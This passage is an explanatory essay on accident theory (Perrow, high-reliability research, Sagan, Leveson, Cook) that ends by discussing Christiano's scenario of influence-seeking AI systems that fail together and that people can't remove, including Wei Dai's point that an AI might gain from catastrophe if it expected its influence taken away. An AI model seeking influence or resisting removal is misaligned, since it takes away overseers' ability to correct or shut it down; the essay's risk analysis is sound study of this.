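Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. In *Organizing for Reliability* (Stanford University Press), an account of the early research describes the best of these organisations as "nearly error free".

These researchers credited the organisations' habits. Staff knew the technology thoroughly, looked for small problems and learned from them, and checked one another's work. On an aircraft carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops landing planes, and a senior officer supervises them. Even the most junior sailor can abort a landing. The navy combined a strict chain of command with local decisions, which seemed to answer Perrow's organisational problem.

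### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the case of US nuclear weapons during the Cold War. There had been no accidental nuclear explosion, which seemed to support high-reliability theory.

He found a long list of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

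In another case, the US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its missile-warning radar in Greenland as a safeguard. If the base went silent, the crew could report whether it had been attacked. In 1968 the bomber crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. There was no nuclear explosion, but one could have destroyed the radar and looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

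Sagan concluded that his evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. But *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that the close calls could support either side, because they may show how lucky the United States was or how well its defences worked.

The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion in about 81 years doesn't settle the question. The true risk could still be as high as 3.7% per year, by the calculation behind Butler and Finelli's argument about flight software, and at that rate an explosion within the next century would be almost certain. A much lower risk would fit the record just as well. Sagan's close calls are therefore useful mainly as evidence of how safeguards interact.

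### Leveson's objection to both sides

Leveson and colleagues argue that both theories confuse reliability with safety. A chemical plant can produce chemicals reliably while poisoning its neighbours. Chernobyl-type reactors had a calculated average of 10,000 years between failures. Perrow defined accidents in terms of failures, and the high-reliability researchers assumed that a system would be safe if everyone in it worked reliably. Neither theory accounts for accidents in which every part meets its specification, as probably happened when the Mars Polar Lander was lost.

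Leveson and colleagues' other main objection is that engineers choose how complex and tightly coupled a design will be. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors, limits how the sectors interact, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. They therefore think that it is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, and that its record isn't evidence that good habits can make a tightly coupled system safe.

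The US ground stop of November 2026 fits this account, but it also shows that how tightly a system is coupled depends on which connections one examines. The system was tightly coupled for delays, since one router installation disrupted flights nationwide through a shared communications network. The aircraft already in the air still landed safely, which suggests looser coupling where collisions were concerned.

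The carriers are a special case too. In peacetime their crews can cancel flights in bad weather, and their technology has changed slowly. A sailor can safely abort a landing because there is usually little other traffic nearby. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may come too close to an aircraft taking off from another runway, and only someone who can see the whole airport can prevent that.

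Leveson and colleagues found one programme that had successfully put safety above everything else. The US Navy's SUBSAFE had gone 45 years without losing a submarine to flooding through the hull. However, it has a narrow aim and no commercial competitors, so a software company could not easily copy it.

Reducing coupling usually means adding slack, which leaves capacity unused or slows work, but the loss may be smaller than managers expect. When Leveson and colleagues modelled NASA's plans to return people to the Moon, rushing development caused so much rework that it shortened the schedule by less than 2%, and it made the design much less safe. The simulation was done by supporters of the method, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of real projects.

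Their objection defeats the claim that whole industries are doomed to have accidents, but not Perrow's conditional claim about systems that remain complex and tightly coupled. Perrow himself thought that air traffic control had reduced both properties through better organisation and technology. The remaining dispute is about how far engineers can reduce complexity and coupling in a given system without stopping it from doing its job.

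### What would count against the theory?

Perrow's theory is hard to test because he gave no way to measure complexity or coupling. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, he admitted that he might have judged them partly by how often each kind of system had accidents. If so, those judgments can't also be used to predict the accidents.

Lists of disasters don't help much in judging whether cascading failures are inevitable, because they leave out similar systems that had none. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), for example, said that Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and the Exxon Valdez had borne out Perrow's warnings "perfectly". The high-reliability studies have the opposite bias, because they chose organisations with good records.

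In a fairer test, engineers would rate the complexity and coupling of many designs without knowing their accident records. They would then compare systems with similar hazards, because an accident at an oil refinery will usually kill more people than one at a bakery, however complex the bakery is. If the complex, tightly coupled designs had no more accidents than the others, that would be evidence against the theory.

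Aviation is the best available evidence against a strong version of the claim that cascading failures are inevitable. Perrow put aircraft in the same category as nuclear plants, yet Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the risk of dying on a commercial flight had fallen from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Airliners gained a great deal of software while becoming about 39 times safer, so any new dangers from the added safeguards clearly didn't cancel out the benefits.

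Aviation has not eliminated accidents, as the two 737 MAX crashes show. It also has an advantage over some other technologies, because a crash destroys one aircraft and investigators can use what they learn to protect the rest. A system whose first serious accident would be irreversible can't be made safe that way.

### Why complex systems always contain faults

Richard Cook, a physician who studied how medical accidents happen, argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that complex systems always run with several faults present. They keep working because they have backups and people work around the problems. An accident happens when several small faults combine, so he considers it "fundamentally wrong" to name one root cause.

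Fixing one cause of an outage may do little to prevent others. Suppose a system has 20 hidden faults and any three together cause an outage. There are 1,140 such combinations. If engineers respond to an outage by removing one of the three faults behind it, they eliminate 171 combinations (15%), including the one that just occurred, and leave 969. Cook adds that repairs often make the system more complex.

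He offers these points as general observations, without data. His rejection of root causes also goes too far if it means that all contributing causes matter equally. If one of the 20 faults were part of every dangerous combination, removing it would prevent every outage. Investigators can accept that an accident had several causes and still ask which repair would prevent the most future accidents.

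### A failure society can't recover from

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applied similar ideas to a whole society in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thinks that training may produce AI systems that tend to increase their own influence. Such a system could score well in training, because good performance leads people to give it more to do. He describes how this could end in disaster:

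1. The systems do useful work, and society comes to depend on them.
2. People fix the small failures, so they may never get a warning serious enough to justify expensive precautions.
3. Eventually society could no longer recover if many systems failed together. Systems that would gain influence from such a collapse then have less reason to behave as intended.
4. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes a few systems fail. The disruption takes others further from the conditions of their training, and they fail too. Frightened people make it worse.

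Much of the last step could happen in an ordinary cascade. Christiano says the key difference from a normal accident is that powerful systems remain afterwards that people probably can't remove. In the comments on the post, though, he wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in the same discussion that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a collapse, so they would have reason to prevent one. He added that all the world's leaders could launch coups at the same time, but that doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai replied that a system might gain more from a catastrophe than from following the rules, especially if it expected people to take its influence away. He cited China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without close coordination.

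Ngo thought the answer depended on whether enough systems could act together against the rest. That would be hard if each had about as much power as a company, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country. After rereading the post later, he became less confident in the scenario because it didn't say what the systems would control or what would make a shock irrecoverable. Tobias Baumann doubted that AI would necessarily make the problem worse, since people and companies also seek influence and society usually keeps them in check to some degree.

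Ngo's complaint about vagueness is the most damaging. Outages already show that automated systems can fail together, but they don't show that the systems still running would resist repair. Correlated failures also don't require systems that seek influence, since many companies could use the same model and it could fail for all of them during the same unusual event. Dung and Mai (2025) warn that layers of protection against AI failures may fail together too.

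### Disruption is not extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate several claims that such scenarios tend to combine. They distinguish common causes from cascades. Neither a common cause nor a cascade explains by itself why the damage would be permanent.

Average losses can hide the danger of a shared weakness. Suppose the electricity and telephone networks each have a 1% chance per year of a failure that costs $10 billion. The expected loss is $200 million a year whether or not the failures are connected. If the failures are independent, both networks fail in the same year once in 10,000 years on average. If one shared weakness causes every failure, both fail together once in 100 years on average, and repair crews have to restore the power without telephones.

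Even a worldwide disaster might leave survivors who could rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore reserve the word "existential" for human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe caused partly by AI, E an existential outcome, and Q the chance of avoiding E if C happens. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

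If C has a 10% chance and Q is 99%, the first term is 0.1%. Suppose there is also a 0.2% chance that people gradually and permanently lose control without any disaster. The total is then 0.3%, and two-thirds of it comes from this gradual loss of control, which containment boundaries in the electricity grid would not prevent. These numbers are only an illustration, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate any probabilities.

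One reply is that past recoveries are weak evidence about Q. People have rebuilt after wars and epidemics, but never in a society that depended on AI systems able to resist removal. Christiano's scenario gives a reason recovery might fail, though it would need much more detail to support an estimate. Waiting for proof that a loss would be permanent would also be a poor policy, because by then it might be too late to act.

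Organisations can test in advance some of the factors that determine Q. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation may keep the legal right to switch off an AI system but lose the practical ability to do so, because it has no other way to do the work. A grid company could test whether it still has that ability by running without its AI models for a day.
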